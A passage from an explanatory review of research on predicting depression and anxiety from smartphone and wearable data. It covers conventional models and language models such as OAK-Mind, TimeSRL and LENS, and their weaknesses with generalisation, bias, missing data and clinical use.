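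*Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could detect changes in symptoms. Clinicians rated the depression and anxiety of 95 South Korean adults twice, two weeks apart, and the model classified each score as having risen, fallen or stayed the same. Its AUC was 0.74 for depression and 0.69 for anxiety when it was given the first score, and 0.57 and 0.59 when it was not.

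The first score helps predict change regardless of phone behaviour, because someone who starts at 0 cannot improve and someone who starts unusually high will probably score lower next time. Without it, the depression model was right 47% of the time, the same as predicting "unchanged" for everyone. The model had little change to detect, since 94 of the 95 participants had no psychiatric diagnosis and the scores that changed typically did so by two or three points. Patients starting treatment might show larger changes, but the study doesn't show whether phone data would detect them.

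Longer records have not solved the problem so far. For *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026) collected daily mood ratings and iPhone data from 24 students for up to a year. A model trained on the whole group generalised poorly. A version that was also given each student's identity did better, but most of its predictive power came from that identity, which mainly indicated how the student usually felt. Separate models for each student found different patterns, and their accuracy was unreliable.

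The Digital Mental Health Study, run by a team from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Apple, is probably the best opportunity to study change. In *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing*, Douglas, Congdon and colleagues (2026) describe 4,539 people who agreed to share iPhone and Apple Watch data for up to 12 months and to complete a PHQ-8 every two weeks. The team has not yet published results on how well the device data predict symptoms.

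Its questionnaire data show how quickly a label can go out of date. Of the participants who began with a score of 10 or more, 89% later scored below 10 at least once, after a fall of at least five points. Of those who began below 10, 39% rose above it at some point by a similar margin. Each person had about 26 scores, so a single crossing may reflect only one good or bad fortnight. But a system that mostly learns to identify people who are usually depressed would still miss many of these swings.

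### Testing on other years and other people

A model that works on the data used to develop it may fail on other data, and few phone studies test for this. The most thorough test is GLOBEM, a benchmark that Xu, Zhang and colleagues built from four yearly cohorts at one American university (*GLOBEM Dataset*, 2022). Between 2018 and 2021, 497 students supplied phone and Fitbit data for ten weeks a year, some in more than one year. The team tested how well 18 algorithms identified students who reported at least mild symptoms. Researchers have since used the same records to test language models.

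The scores below are balanced accuracies, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 0.50. The table shows the algorithm that did best within a single year and two that did best across years.

| Algorithm | Same students, later weeks | A year left out of training | Before and after the pandemic began | Same students, another year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule mining | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
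| Separate model for each sensor, then combined | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Reorder, designed to generalise | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The algorithm that performed best within a single year did no better than guessing on data from another year. Reorder, which learns by putting shuffled stretches of behaviour back in order, did slightly better across years. But a positive result from a test with 55% sensitivity and specificity would raise a person's chance of having depression from 10% to only about 12%. Xu and colleagues describe Reorder as far from ready for practical use.

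This was also a fairly easy test, because the university, season and type of participant were the same every year. The pandemic explains part of the decline, since daily steps dropped by nearly half after it began. But the years differed in other ways, and a simple model could identify the year a student's data came from with 91% accuracy.

The scores in the first column may also be too high. The algorithms were trained on the first 80% of each student's records and tested on the last 20%, so they could have learned to recognise individuals. When the team gave another simple model 50 days of data from each participant in each year, it matched new days to the correct record, out of 705, 46% of the time. An algorithm that recognises a student who was depressed in April can predict that she is depressed in May without having learned anything about depression.

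Accuracy also falls as samples become larger and more varied. Adler and colleagues note that early tools, tested on small groups of similar people, predicted depression about as accurately as general practitioners, while tools tested on larger and more diverse groups did only slightly better than chance. Their own model used location, phone use and estimated sleep from people across the United States. Its AUC was 0.55 for people who were not in its training data, where 0.5 is chance.

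### The same behaviour in different lives

To find the reason, Adler and colleagues compared how their model ranked people from different groups. The model gave a healthy unemployed person a higher risk than a depressed person from another employment group 62% of the time. It ranked healthy people without jobs above depressed people with jobs 57% of the time. The model had no information about employment, but it had learned to treat the routines of people without jobs as signs of depression.

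Some of the links between behaviour and depression even reversed from one group to another:

| Behaviour | Linked with less depression among | Linked with more depression among |
|---|---|---|
| Regular daily movements | Employed people | People on disability benefits |
| Time spread evenly across more places | Families earning $60,000 to $99,999 | Families earning under $20,000 |
| More time travelling | People with health insurance | People without it |
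| More phone use in the morning | People aged 18 to 25 | People aged 65 to 74 |

Adler and colleagues suggest that poorer and disabled people may travel for stressful reasons, such as visiting offices to obtain government payments. They collected the data between 2019 and 2021, when travel could also mean that a person had a job with a high risk of catching COVID-19. Younger people may use their phones more for entertainment and socialising, and older people more for errands.

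Some of the groups were small, with 43 uninsured people and 22 aged 65 to 74, and the team compared many behaviours across many groups, so individual rows of the table may not replicate in another sample. The general problem is easier to accept because its causes are obvious. If going out means seeing friends for one person and queuing at a benefits office for another, a model that averages over them will be wrong about at least one.

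The definitions themselves can cause errors, for example when someone works nights. Kim, Kim and colleagues count movement between midnight and six in the morning as nocturnal activity, which was higher among people with high depression scores. They look for the start and end of sleep between eight in the evening and noon. A nurse who gets home at eight in the morning and sleeps until four in the afternoon would record high nocturnal activity and wake outside that window, even if she were not depressed.

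The same difficulty arises with parents of young babies. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PocketPPD* that staying at home and being up at night may reflect caring for a baby. They built a model for new mothers that uses the regularity of their routines at different times of day as well as the amount of activity. In a four-week study of 61 Japanese mothers, it had an AUC of 0.75 with phone data alone. That is better than most general models, and it supports Adler and colleagues' suggestion that developers build tools for particular groups. But with only 61 participants, the figure could change a lot in a second study.

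More powerful models cannot solve this problem with the same data. The phone readings of Mara, the woman in the worked example, contained no sign of her sprained ankle. A language model could take the injury into account only if someone mentioned it in the prompt. Adding details such as age and income is easier, but Adler and colleagues cite earlier work in which such details did not necessarily improve predictions.

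*Illuminating the Unseen* (2024) examined eight algorithms for detecting depression and also found bias among them, though one showed no gap between groups in accuracy or false alarms. The bias was smaller in data from the start of the pandemic in 2020, possibly because lockdown affected everyone's behaviour so strongly that other differences mattered less. An algorithm can perform equally badly for every group, so a small gap means little unless overall accuracy is good.

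Kim, Park and colleagues found that their model correctly predicted changes in anxiety for 70% of people over 27 and 50% of younger people, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 48 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real gap, so it is weak evidence that the model works equally well for both age groups.

### Missing data and dropout

Accuracy figures cover only the people whose data were good enough to analyse. In several of these cohorts, this requirement excluded a quarter to nearly half of the participants.

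| Study | Phones | Enrolled | Analysed or completed | Main reasons for loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aalbers and colleagues | Android | 405 | 217 (54%) | Too few days of data, no phone data, iPhone |
| Kim, Park and colleagues | Samsung | 158 | 95 (60%) | No permission to record app use |
| Kim, Kim and colleagues | Both | 455 | 277 (61%) | Gaps in phone data or daily ratings |
| Adler and colleagues | Android | 938 | 650 (69%) | Missing questionnaires |
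| Douglas and colleagues | iPhone | 4,539 | 3,332 (73%) | Left before 12 months |
| Di Matteo and colleagues | Android | 112 | 84 (75%) | Gaps in phone data |

A screening service would face the same losses. Suppose 60% of both depressed and non-depressed people supply usable data. The 75% test would then flag 450 of the 1,000 depressed people in the earlier example, instead of 750. The service would also have to decide what to tell people it had no estimate for, since some might take silence to mean that they were well.

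Depressed people may be less likely to supply data. In the Digital Mental Health Study, 80% of people with few or no symptoms at the start completed the year, compared with 62% of those with severe depression. Age made a bigger difference, with 65% of participants aged 18 to 25 finishing, compared with 90% of those over 65. These rates are high for this kind of research. The team paid participants, lent them watches and contacted them when data went missing. An ordinary app would probably lose more people, and sooner.

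Phones themselves can cause gaps in the data. Di Matteo and colleagues found that Android's battery-saving features made their app take readings less often than programmed. Apple restricts the logging of app use, so a model built on app data from Android phones may have no iPhone equivalent. Aalbers and colleagues cite research linking Android ownership with lower income and education, so a model tested only on Android phones has been tested on a different mix of people than one tested only on iPhones. *Illuminating the Unseen* notes that studies often fail to consider device type.

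Researchers usually test how well a model handles gaps in the data by deleting values at random, but this test is too easy. Kim, Kim and colleagues deleted up to 80% of the daily ratings this way and found that their depression model still performed well. Real gaps are often not random. Someone who stops answering because she can't get out of bed leaves a gap on the days that matter most, and a model that fills it with her typical values will make her look better than she is.

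### What happens when someone acts on an estimate

Researchers in these cohorts compared the models' output with symptoms but did not use it to decide who got care. The studies can show how often an estimate agrees with a questionnaire, but not whether telling people about the estimate helps them. Even a moderately accurate estimate could help by prompting a useful conversation, and a more accurate one could still do harm if it led people to cancel appointments. People may also change their behaviour once they know what the app measures, such as by carrying the phone on a walk to keep their score down.

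Depression scores in the Digital Mental Health Study fell over the first three months, most steeply among those who started with the worst symptoms, although the study offered no treatment. Douglas and colleagues suggest that people may be more likely to join when they feel particularly bad, and then return towards their usual state. Taking part may also have helped, since 65% of those surveyed said that filling in the regular symptom questionnaires had improved their mental health. Many people flagged by a screening service at their worst would probably improve over the next three months even if the flag had no effect. To measure the flag's effect, the service would need to compare them with similar people who had not been flagged.

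## Language models tested on recorded phone data

The cohort studies above mostly used conventional models, but researchers have since tested language models on the same kind of records. They give the model a stretch of one person's data from a finished study and compare its answer with the questionnaire that person filled in at the time. These tests cost little and put nobody at risk. The main ones use two sets of American student records, GLOBEM and the College Experience dataset from Dartmouth College.

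### The same answer for everyone

The College Experience dataset covers 215 students between 2017 and 2022. Their phones logged movement, sleep, location and phone use. Feng and colleagues divided the records into 24,778 samples, each pairing two weeks of phone data with a PHQ-4 severity level. There were 15,477 normal samples, 6,524 mild, 1,795 moderate and 982 severe.

Each model received one week of data and had to forecast the student's level at the end of the following week. The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight family, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For comparison, they trained six conventional models and four neural networks on the same records.

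With zero-shot prompts, every language model gave nearly all the students the same answer.

| Model | Usual answer | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Normal (100% of samples) | 55% | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | Moderate (92%) | 8% | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | Normal (100%) | 55% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | Mild (98%) | 31% | 0.13 |

The 55% is just the share of normal samples in the test data. The figure for GPT-4.1 was calculated from its results for each level because the paper's accuracy column lists zero for that model, evidently a misprint.

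The kind of harm therefore depended on the model. A service using Qwen3-4B would have reassured every student, including all the severely ill ones. Qwen3-8B rated no student as normal or mild, so using it would have alarmed every healthy student. If the service had switched from the 4B version to the 8B version, expecting a modest improvement, it would have gone from flagging no students to flagging all of them.

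Few-shot prompts worked much better. The paper's percentages imply that 238 of about 5,170 test samples were severe, so we can work out how many of these each model found.

| Model | Severe samples found | Wrongly called severe | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, few-shot | 91 (38%) | 118 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-4B, few-shot | 95 (40%) | 124 | 0.44 |
| Logistic regression | 157 (66%) | 339 | 0.50 |
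| Transformer trained on the records | 117 (49%) | 10 | 0.58 |

Logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted measures, found 66 more severe samples than GPT-4.1 but raised 221 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing a severe case is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and most clinicians would probably say it is. The transformer, the type of neural network that language models are built on, was trained here only on the students' behaviour. It found more severe samples than GPT-4.1 and raised fewer false alarms.

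Other methods of improving the language models' results worked less well. Fine-tuning never raised macro-F1 above 0.38. When Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the average behaviour of students at each severity level, it identified 78% of the severe samples, but only by labelling about 2,200 samples as severe.

### Recognising the student

All these scores come from students whose earlier data the models had been trained on. Feng and colleagues used the earliest 70% of each student's samples for training, the next 10% for choosing settings and the last 20% for testing. The conventional models and neural networks in the second table also received a code identifying the student.

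The models relied heavily on that code. Without it, logistic regression found 24% of the severe samples instead of 66%, and only 4.5% of its "severe" labels were correct. This is no better than labelling samples at random, since 4.6% of all test samples were severe. The transformer found 12% of the severe samples instead of 49%, and about 4% of its "severe" labels were correct. The simplest neural network found no severe samples.

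With the code, the simplest network and the transformer had identical results for severe cases to four decimal places. This may be a copying error, but it could also happen if both had memorised which few students were usually severe.

The few-shot prompts contained no such code, but a recent example from the same student includes that student's recent severity level. Mental health often changes little from one week to the next, so a model could do fairly well by repeating the level in the example. This would explain why GPT-4.1 and all three sizes of Qwen3 had macro-F1 scores between 0.441 and 0.442. The paper doesn't compare these models with a rule that repeats the last known level. Adler and colleagues found that a similar rule easily beat their personalised model.

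Feng and colleagues also gave the models more data, one day at a time, until the record reached the day of the questionnaire. The language models and neural networks were most accurate with the first week alone. They present this as a strength because it would allow early warnings. But the PHQ-4 covers the previous two weeks, so the extra days should have helped a model that was using behaviour. The extra days didn't help, which suggests that the models got most of their accuracy from something other than behaviour.

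Screening involves students with no history, so the relevant results are those without examples or codes. In that setting, the language models gave the same answer every time, and the "severe" labels from logistic regression and the transformer were no better than chance. The study is more relevant to monitoring, where a service already has a person's earlier scores, but researchers still need to show that the phone data add something to those scores.

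### Estimating change with several agents

Ji and colleagues designed their system, OAK-Mind, for people who already have a PHQ-4 score. It has three layers of agents. The first describes changes in four kinds of behaviour between two fortnights, and the second merges those descriptions. To judge whether symptoms have changed, the last agent estimates new answers to the two depression or two anxiety items of the PHQ-4, adds them up and compares the total with the student's first one. A difference of even one point counts as "improved" or "worsened", though Ji and colleagues acknowledge that such a small change may not be clinically meaningful.

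The test used one pair of fortnights from each of 124 students in GLOBEM and 40 in the College Experience dataset. The conventional models had not been trained on data from any of these students, which made the test fairer. The language model was GPT-5.4, the most recent in the studies discussed here. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which chance is 0.33.

| Method | Depression, GLOBEM | Depression, College Experience | Anxiety, GLOBEM | Anxiety, College Experience |
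|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "stable" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4, one plain prompt | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Best conventional model | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| OAK-Mind | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4 matched the constant guess on every measure in three of the four tests, and its accuracy was slightly lower in the fourth. Prompts adapted from three earlier papers did little better, with balanced accuracies from 0.30 to 0.44.

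OAK-Mind performed much better than direct prompting with the same model and data, at least for depression. For anxiety, it was only 0.01 ahead of the best conventional model. It also outperformed direct prompting with four other language models tested on GLOBEM, so the improvement was not limited to GPT-5.4.

The samples are small, though. For depression, OAK-Mind was right about roughly 14 more of the 124 GLOBEM students than the constant guess was, and about five more of the 40 College Experience students. With 40 students, an accuracy of 52% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so the range includes the constant guess's 40%. Ji and colleagues averaged five runs of each method, which evens out randomness in the model's answers but not chance differences in which students were tested.

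On the GLOBEM depression test, OAK-Mind's macro-F1 was 0.46, well below its balanced accuracy of 0.57. The other three tests show no such gap. A gap that large usually means that a model almost never gets one of the classes right. That class is unlikely to be "stable". Stable students made up 45% of the test, so a system that always got them wrong could be right at most 55% of the time, and OAK-Mind was right 56% of the time. The weak class is therefore probably "improved" or "worsened", but the paper does not give separate results for them. If it is "worsened", the system would rarely detect that a student's depression was getting worse, which is what a monitoring service most needs to do, and the prompts that encourage a verdict of improvement would be a plausible cause.

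It is also unclear how much the phone data contributed, because the first questionnaire score alone limits how a student's score can change. Ji and colleagues intended the merging agent to allow for this. They tested versions of OAK-Mind without various parts, and for depression in GLOBEM the balanced accuracies were:

| Version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.57 |
| No background knowledge from research | 0.54 |
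| One agent for all four kinds of behaviour | 0.49 |
| No questionnaire step | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire step only | 0.36 |

Every version received the phone data. Testing a version with only the first score would show whether the agents were interpreting behaviour or mostly estimating how a student's score could change. Kim, Park and colleagues' model depended heavily on the first score.

The conditions were also favourable because Ji and colleagues used only fortnights with complete data and, for College Experience, only iPhone users. The results therefore leave out people with gaps in their records.

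### Training a model to summarise behaviour

OAK-Mind relies on instructions alone, but *TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write better summaries of behaviour. The model first describes a fortnight of phone and wearable data in words, then uses only that description to estimate a depression or anxiety score from 0 to 6. The idea is that "sleep became irregular and then recovered" means much the same at any university, whereas the raw figures depend on the devices and the year.

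Nobody has a set of correct summaries to train on, so the team rewarded good scores instead. For each fortnight, the model wrote eight summaries, each followed by an estimate. If the estimate was *p* and the student's real score was *y*, the reward was:

Reward = exp[−(*p* − *y*)² / (2 × 1.2²)]

A correct estimate earns 1, an estimate off by one point earns 0.71, and an estimate off by three points earns 0.04. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of summaries and estimates that earned more than the average of the eight.

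In the main test, the team trained on two years of GLOBEM data and tested on a third year. They divided the College Experience students into three groups, trained on two and tested on the third. The table shows the average error in points.

| Method | Anxiety, GLOBEM | Depression, GLOBEM | Anxiety, College Experience | Depression, College Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, plain prompt | 2.22 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 3.26 |
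| Qwen3-4B, summary first, untrained | 3.42 | 4.20 | 3.94 | 4.58 |
| GPT-5.0, plain prompt | 1.37 | 1.68 | 1.58 | 1.70 |
| GPT-5.0, summary first, untrained | 1.66 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained without a summary | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Best conventional model | 1.28 | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| TimeSRL | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.13 |

When the untrained Qwen3-4B wrote a summary first, its average error was above 3 points in all four tests. Always answering 3 would have been more accurate, because that answer can never be more than three points out. Students in these datasets mostly have low scores, so errors this large must come mainly from estimates that were far too high.

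Feng and colleagues found the opposite error when they tested the same model, Qwen3-4B, on records from the same dataset. It called every student normal. The two teams worded the task differently, and one asked for a severity level while the other asked for a score. If those differences explain why the model flagged too many students in one study and none in the other, the accuracy of one prompt is a poor guide to the accuracy of another, and developers need to test a prompt again after rewording it.

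One of the paper's examples suggests how the overestimates arise. A student with a real anxiety score of 1 spent a fortnight mostly at home and slept only 2.3 hours on the ninth night. The untrained models, GPT-5.0 and Qwen3-4B, focused their summaries on that night and on signs of isolation, and estimated scores of 4 and 6. The trained model described the bad night as an isolated event, noted the longer nights before and after it, and estimated 1. Fan and colleagues say that a few such cases cannot establish a general pattern. Even so, an untrained model's summary is itself a risk, because a clinician who read only the summary would see mainly what the model had emphasised.

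Training more than halved Qwen3-4B's error for depression, but it put the model ahead of the best conventional methods by at most 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. TimeSRL did better when tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, where conventional methods are weakest. When Fan and colleagues trained it on College Experience and tested it on GLOBEM, its average error for depression was 1.43, compared with 3.19 for Reorder, the conventional method designed to generalise. Reorder could use only the measures that the two datasets had in common, while a language model can read descriptions of whatever a phone records. This is a practical advantage for a service whose users have many different devices.

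The paper's tables don't include the average error of a constant guess, so the reported average error of about 1.2 is hard to interpret. For example, if ten students scored 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6, a program that always answered 1 would have an average error of 1.3 and would miss both students above the usual cut-off of 3. The reward encourages such answers when the data are uninformative, because an estimate near the most common scores is rarely far off. Usefulness for screening depends on how many students above the cut-off get an estimate below it, which an average error doesn't measure.

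### Patients with depression

Most students in these datasets are well most of the time. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Digital Phenotyping* (2025), Yuan and colleagues instead used phone and wearable data from people having major depressive episodes to predict changes in the severity of their depression. Language models with few-shot prompts or fine-tuning did better than conventional models given the same measures. Feng and colleagues found the reverse in students. Fine-tuning only the layer that turns the input into vectors worked better than a method that adjusts the model more widely.

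This technology is more promising for patients because their symptoms can change more. Results from patients may not carry over to healthy people, or even to other patients if the model has no examples to learn from. When Ji and colleagues adapted Yuan and colleagues' zero-shot prompt for students, its balanced accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.42. The patients were already known to be ill, so the study of them is evidence about monitoring, not screening.

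### Evidence from text

Language models learn mainly from text, so tests on people's own words help show whether the models can judge mental health when the input suits them. The results don't measure how well the models would do with phone behaviour data.

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on transcripts of 555 interviews. Interviewers asked people about stressful experiences, how they coped and who supported them, but not directly about psychiatric symptoms. Each person also had a structured diagnostic interview, which is a better standard for checking the models' answers than the short questionnaires used in most phone studies. The models were given zero-shot prompts and answered yes or no for each condition.

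| Condition | Share of people with it | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 14.6% | 85% | 86% |
| Anxiety disorder | 27.0% | 73% | 72% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 22.5% | 77% | 81% |
| Any current disorder | 51.7% | 52% | 65% |

For depression and anxiety, the best models were about as accurate as answering "no" to everyone. However, Zhu and colleagues also report correlations of 0.16 to 0.38 between the models' answers and the diagnoses, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. This suggests the models extracted a little information from the transcripts.

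All five models classified depression more accurately in men than in women. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, classified 91% of men and 82% of women correctly. The gap may reflect bias, or only that fewer of the men were depressed, which would make "no" the right answer more often.

Zhu and colleagues counted certain words and phrases in the short explanations that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote before each answer. For anxiety and PTSD, the explanations mentioned more symptoms in cases the model missed than in cases it caught. The explanations for missed anxiety cases also contained more about coping, support from others and continuing to function. For depression, the explanations for missed cases had fewer mentions of disruption to work, social life or daily routines. The model apparently answered "no" for people who were managing despite the symptoms it had noted.

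Counting keywords is crude, and a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, as Zhu and colleagues point out. But the pattern matters for phone data because a phone records a lot about whether someone is functioning and almost nothing about how they feel. A severely depressed person who is still functioning might at least mention symptoms in an interview.

Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression*, a September 2026 press release, announced that language models can analyse teenagers' smartphone data and predict depressed moods within days. According to Isaac Treves, who led the study, the models analyse text entries, so the study is evidence about what teenagers type, not about their sleep or movements. A depressed mood is also not the same as a depressive disorder. The team is now working on an app that would respond to predictions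 by nudging teenagers towards more positive thoughts. A press release is not enough evidence to judge how many of those nudges would reach the right people.

Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of words and phrases that adolescents use about suicide, and tested it on 171,468 labelled entries from phone keyboards. *Identifying Suicide-Related Language in Smartphone Keyboard Entries Among High-Risk Adolescents* reports that the list identified suicide-related text better than language models with few-shot prompts, and better than word lists compiled without young people in mind. The results suggest that knowing how teenagers write mattered more than having a general model.

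NIH's *A child's language may predict the arrival of depression and anxiety disorders* (2026) describes models that used the way children talked about early stress in interviews to predict symptoms and diagnoses up to six years later. Researchers in that study asked the children about difficult events, which a phone collecting data in the background cannot do.

### Is the model or the data the limit?

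The results on phone data may be weak because language models are poor at reading long tables of numbers, in which case better models or methods will help. Alternatively, the data may contain too little information about anxiety and depression for any model to do well.

The constant guesses favour the first explanation. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer for nearly everybody when asked directly, but did better than chance on the same records with OAK-Mind's structure. Training cut Qwen3-4B's errors by 44% to 65%. Feng and colleagues found that language models did best with five broad weekly measures instead of 35 daily ones, which also suggests that the models have trouble with detail. Models clearly fail to use some of the information in phone data when someone pastes a table into a prompt.

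Evidence on whether larger models do better is mixed. In Feng and colleagues' few-shot tests, GPT-4.1 did no better than a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. But if all the models were mainly repeating the level in the example, size would make no difference, even if the phone data were informative. In Fan and colleagues' tests, where the plain prompts contained no examples, GPT-5.0 made much smaller errors than Qwen3-4B. A model newer than GPT-5.4 might need less help than OAK-Mind provides.

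The second explanation is favoured because very different methods stop improving at about the same point. After training, TimeSRL had almost the same average error as conventional methods that work quite differently, and OAK-Mind matched them for anxiety. Feng and colleagues trained neural networks that had thousands of samples and did not need to read text, but without the students' identities these networks did little better than making the same guess every time. The most likely reason the results are so similar is that the methods have found most of what the data contain, or at least most of what can be confirmed with a short questionnaire.

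Phone data contain some relevant information. *Measuring activation during behavioral activation therapy* studied adolescents who had lost interest or pleasure in things and were having a therapy that encourages them to do more. A language model rated how active they were from their written entries. Those who visited more places and spent less time at home had higher ratings and reported more activity on a questionnaire. Distance from home was unrelated to either measure. But activity is a behaviour, so a phone can record it fairly directly, unlike worry or guilt.

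Present evidence suggests that the language model limits how well plain prompts perform, while the data limit the best systems. Better language models should therefore improve careless designs without making the best ones much better. The main reason for doubt is that OAK-Mind scored clearly higher than the conventional models on depression, but that result comes from 164 students.

Researchers could run a cheap experiment to help determine how much the phone data contributes, by running OAK-Mind again with each student's own first questionnaire but another student's phone data. If accuracy barely fell, the phone data had contributed very little. If it fell to chance, the system's predictions had depended on the students' behaviour data, and a larger trial with patients would be worth the cost.

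## Experiments with clinicians and users who read the estimates

The tests on recorded data ended when the model produced its answer. In practice, a clinician or the phone's owner would read that answer, and either might know something that exposes a mistake. Whether they would catch it depends on what information the text includes and how people respond to advice from a machine.

### GPT-4's summaries of phone data

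*From Classification to Clinical Insights* (Englhardt, Ma and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how language models interpret phone data and what clinicians think of the results. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, all now several generations old. Each model received 28 days of data on 16 measures from a student in the GLOBEM records and had to classify the student as depressed or not.

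The task was easier than real screening. The models only had to tell students with no symptoms from students who scored 6 or more on the PHQ-4, because the team left out everyone who scored from 1 to 5. Half of the 90 test samples came from the high-scoring group. PaLM 2 did best, with an accuracy of 61.1% when the prompt explained each measure and asked for step-by-step reasoning. That is 55 correct answers out of 90, ten more than guessing would average and two more than the best conventional model. With so few samples, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Englhardt and colleagues call this accuracy far too low for clinical screening.

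The answers also depended heavily on the prompt. When the team added the official diagnostic criteria for depression, GPT-4 labelled 89 of the 90 samples as depressed. When they asked for a severity score instead of a yes or no, all three models always chose the middle of the range.

The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the team came to see this text as more useful than the labels. Fifteen volunteers compared 480 passages of it with the underlying data. The three models and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 each wrote 120 of the passages. GPT-4 did best, but about a quarter of its passages contained at least one wrong number.

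Under this standard, a single wrong number failed the whole passage, however little the number mattered. But the volunteers checked only numbers and trends, and were told to ignore any conclusions about mental health. The summary of Mara's fortnight would therefore have passed, even though it wrongly described the effects of a sprained ankle as withdrawal.

### What clinicians thought of the summaries

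Englhardt and colleagues then interviewed eight mental health professionals for an hour each. The clinicians looked at graphs of one student's data, read GPT-4's summary of the same data, and asked the model their own questions.

The clinicians liked that the model pointed out particular dates, such as a night with very little sleep, and its written observations generally impressed them more than the graphs. They imagined using it to go through the data with a patient, check whether a new treatment was helping, or find questions to ask. All eight were moderately to strongly interested in having such a tool, but they did not want it to apply diagnostic labels. One said that it "could cause less harm if it provided questions for a therapist to ask".

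The clinicians also noticed errors. One asked about something the data did not cover, and GPT-4 apparently made up an answer. Some called it a "leap" to treat staying at home as a sign of depression, since the person might work there. A therapist who treats eating disorders objected to the idea that more walking is always good. Another imagined a model attributing a teenager's distress to TikTok because it had data only on app use, when the teenager's parents drank heavily and had money problems.

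These examples suggest that experienced clinicians can spot some errors, but the conditions made it easy. The clinicians had an hour for one stranger's data, no patient to attend to, and researchers asking for their reactions. Englhardt and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician in a real session may not be able to check the model's output while listening to the patient. They also didn't measure how many errors the clinicians missed. One participant said she would "love" to have the tool, but could see herself just relying on GPT-4 if she were rushing before a session.

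### Narratives about feelings that no sensor recorded

GPT-4's summaries mostly described behaviour. A newer system, *LENS* (Xu, Pillai and colleagues, 2025), also describes how the person felt. The study collected data for 90 days from 258 American adults with diagnosed major depression. Participants wore a Garmin watch, ran an Android app and rated their symptoms three times a day, which produced 50,957 sets of ratings. Each set covered the previous four hours, apart from a question about the previous night's sleep.

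To turn the ratings into training text, the team divided each symptom's scale of 0 to 100 into "not at all", "sometimes", "often" and "constantly". A language model then rewrote sentences based on these labels as a fluent paragraph. The team trained LENS to produce that paragraph from the matching four hours of heart rate, steps, movement, location, phone unlocking and estimated stress, along with sleep and conversation time.

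The system therefore learns to write what the patient would have said, using data that contain none of the patient's words. It might state that someone often felt hopeless that morning, when the sensors recorded only a slow heart rate and few steps. A clinician could easily mistake such a sentence for the patient's own report. The clinician can check a sentence such as "steps fell by 80%" against the record, but would have to ask the patient about hopelessness, because nothing in the record would confirm or refute it.

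Thoughts of self-harm are the most worrying case. For this question, 91.3% of ratings fell in the "not at all" band, partly because the study excluded people who were actively suicidal. A narrative that said the patient had no such thoughts would usually be right, whatever the sensors had recorded. The bands also hide some warning signs, because "not at all" covers ratings from 0 to 25. Someone who rated these thoughts at 20 would appear in the training text as having none.

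### How accurate the narratives are

Xu and colleagues measured accuracy by having another language model compare each LENS narrative with the one based on the patient's own ratings. A symptom scored 1 point if its severity was the same in both narratives, 0.75 if it differed by one level, 0.25 if it differed by two, and 0 if only one narrative described the symptom as present. Symptoms absent from both did not count, and LENS averaged 0.601 across the rest. A narrative that identified every symptom correctly but was always one level off on severity would score 0.75.

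When the question concerned a single symptom, LENS scored 0.732, but a program that ignored the sensors might do as well. The paper reports how often participants gave each answer to the nine depression questions. Based on those frequencies, a program that always gave the best fixed answer to each question would score about 0.75 if near misses earn the same partial credit as before, or about 0.67 if calling an absent symptom mild earns nothing. The comparison is rough because the LENS score also covers anxiety and other questions, but it suggests that LENS is at best modestly better than such a program.

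The team gave LENS another participant's sensor data, which is the kind of experiment that would help to explain OAK-Mind's results. The narrative score fell from 0.601 to 0.480, so the sensor data made a difference. But the score was still four-fifths of the original, probably because everyone in the study had depression and a typical account of a depressed person is partly true of most of them.

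The quality of the wording barely changed. Two standard measures of how closely a narrative resembles the correct one fell by 0.001 and 0.002. A clinician who received a narrative generated from the wrong patient's data would probably notice nothing odd in the writing.

Thirteen professionals, mostly therapists and psychologists, also rated 117 narratives, 39 from LENS and the rest from two general models without this training. LENS scored 4.23 out of 5 for mentioning the symptoms but only 2.61 for describing their severity correctly, where a 2 meant that three to five of 12 severities were right and a 3 meant six or seven. Its narratives therefore mentioned nearly all the symptoms but got roughly half of the severities right, or fewer. A general model that read the sensor data as graphs received similar ratings, with no significant differences.

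The raters had the patient's true symptoms beside each narrative. That was a sensible way to measure accuracy, but it means the study can't show whether a clinician would notice the mistakes. A clinician using LENS would not have this information, and would not need the narrative if they did.

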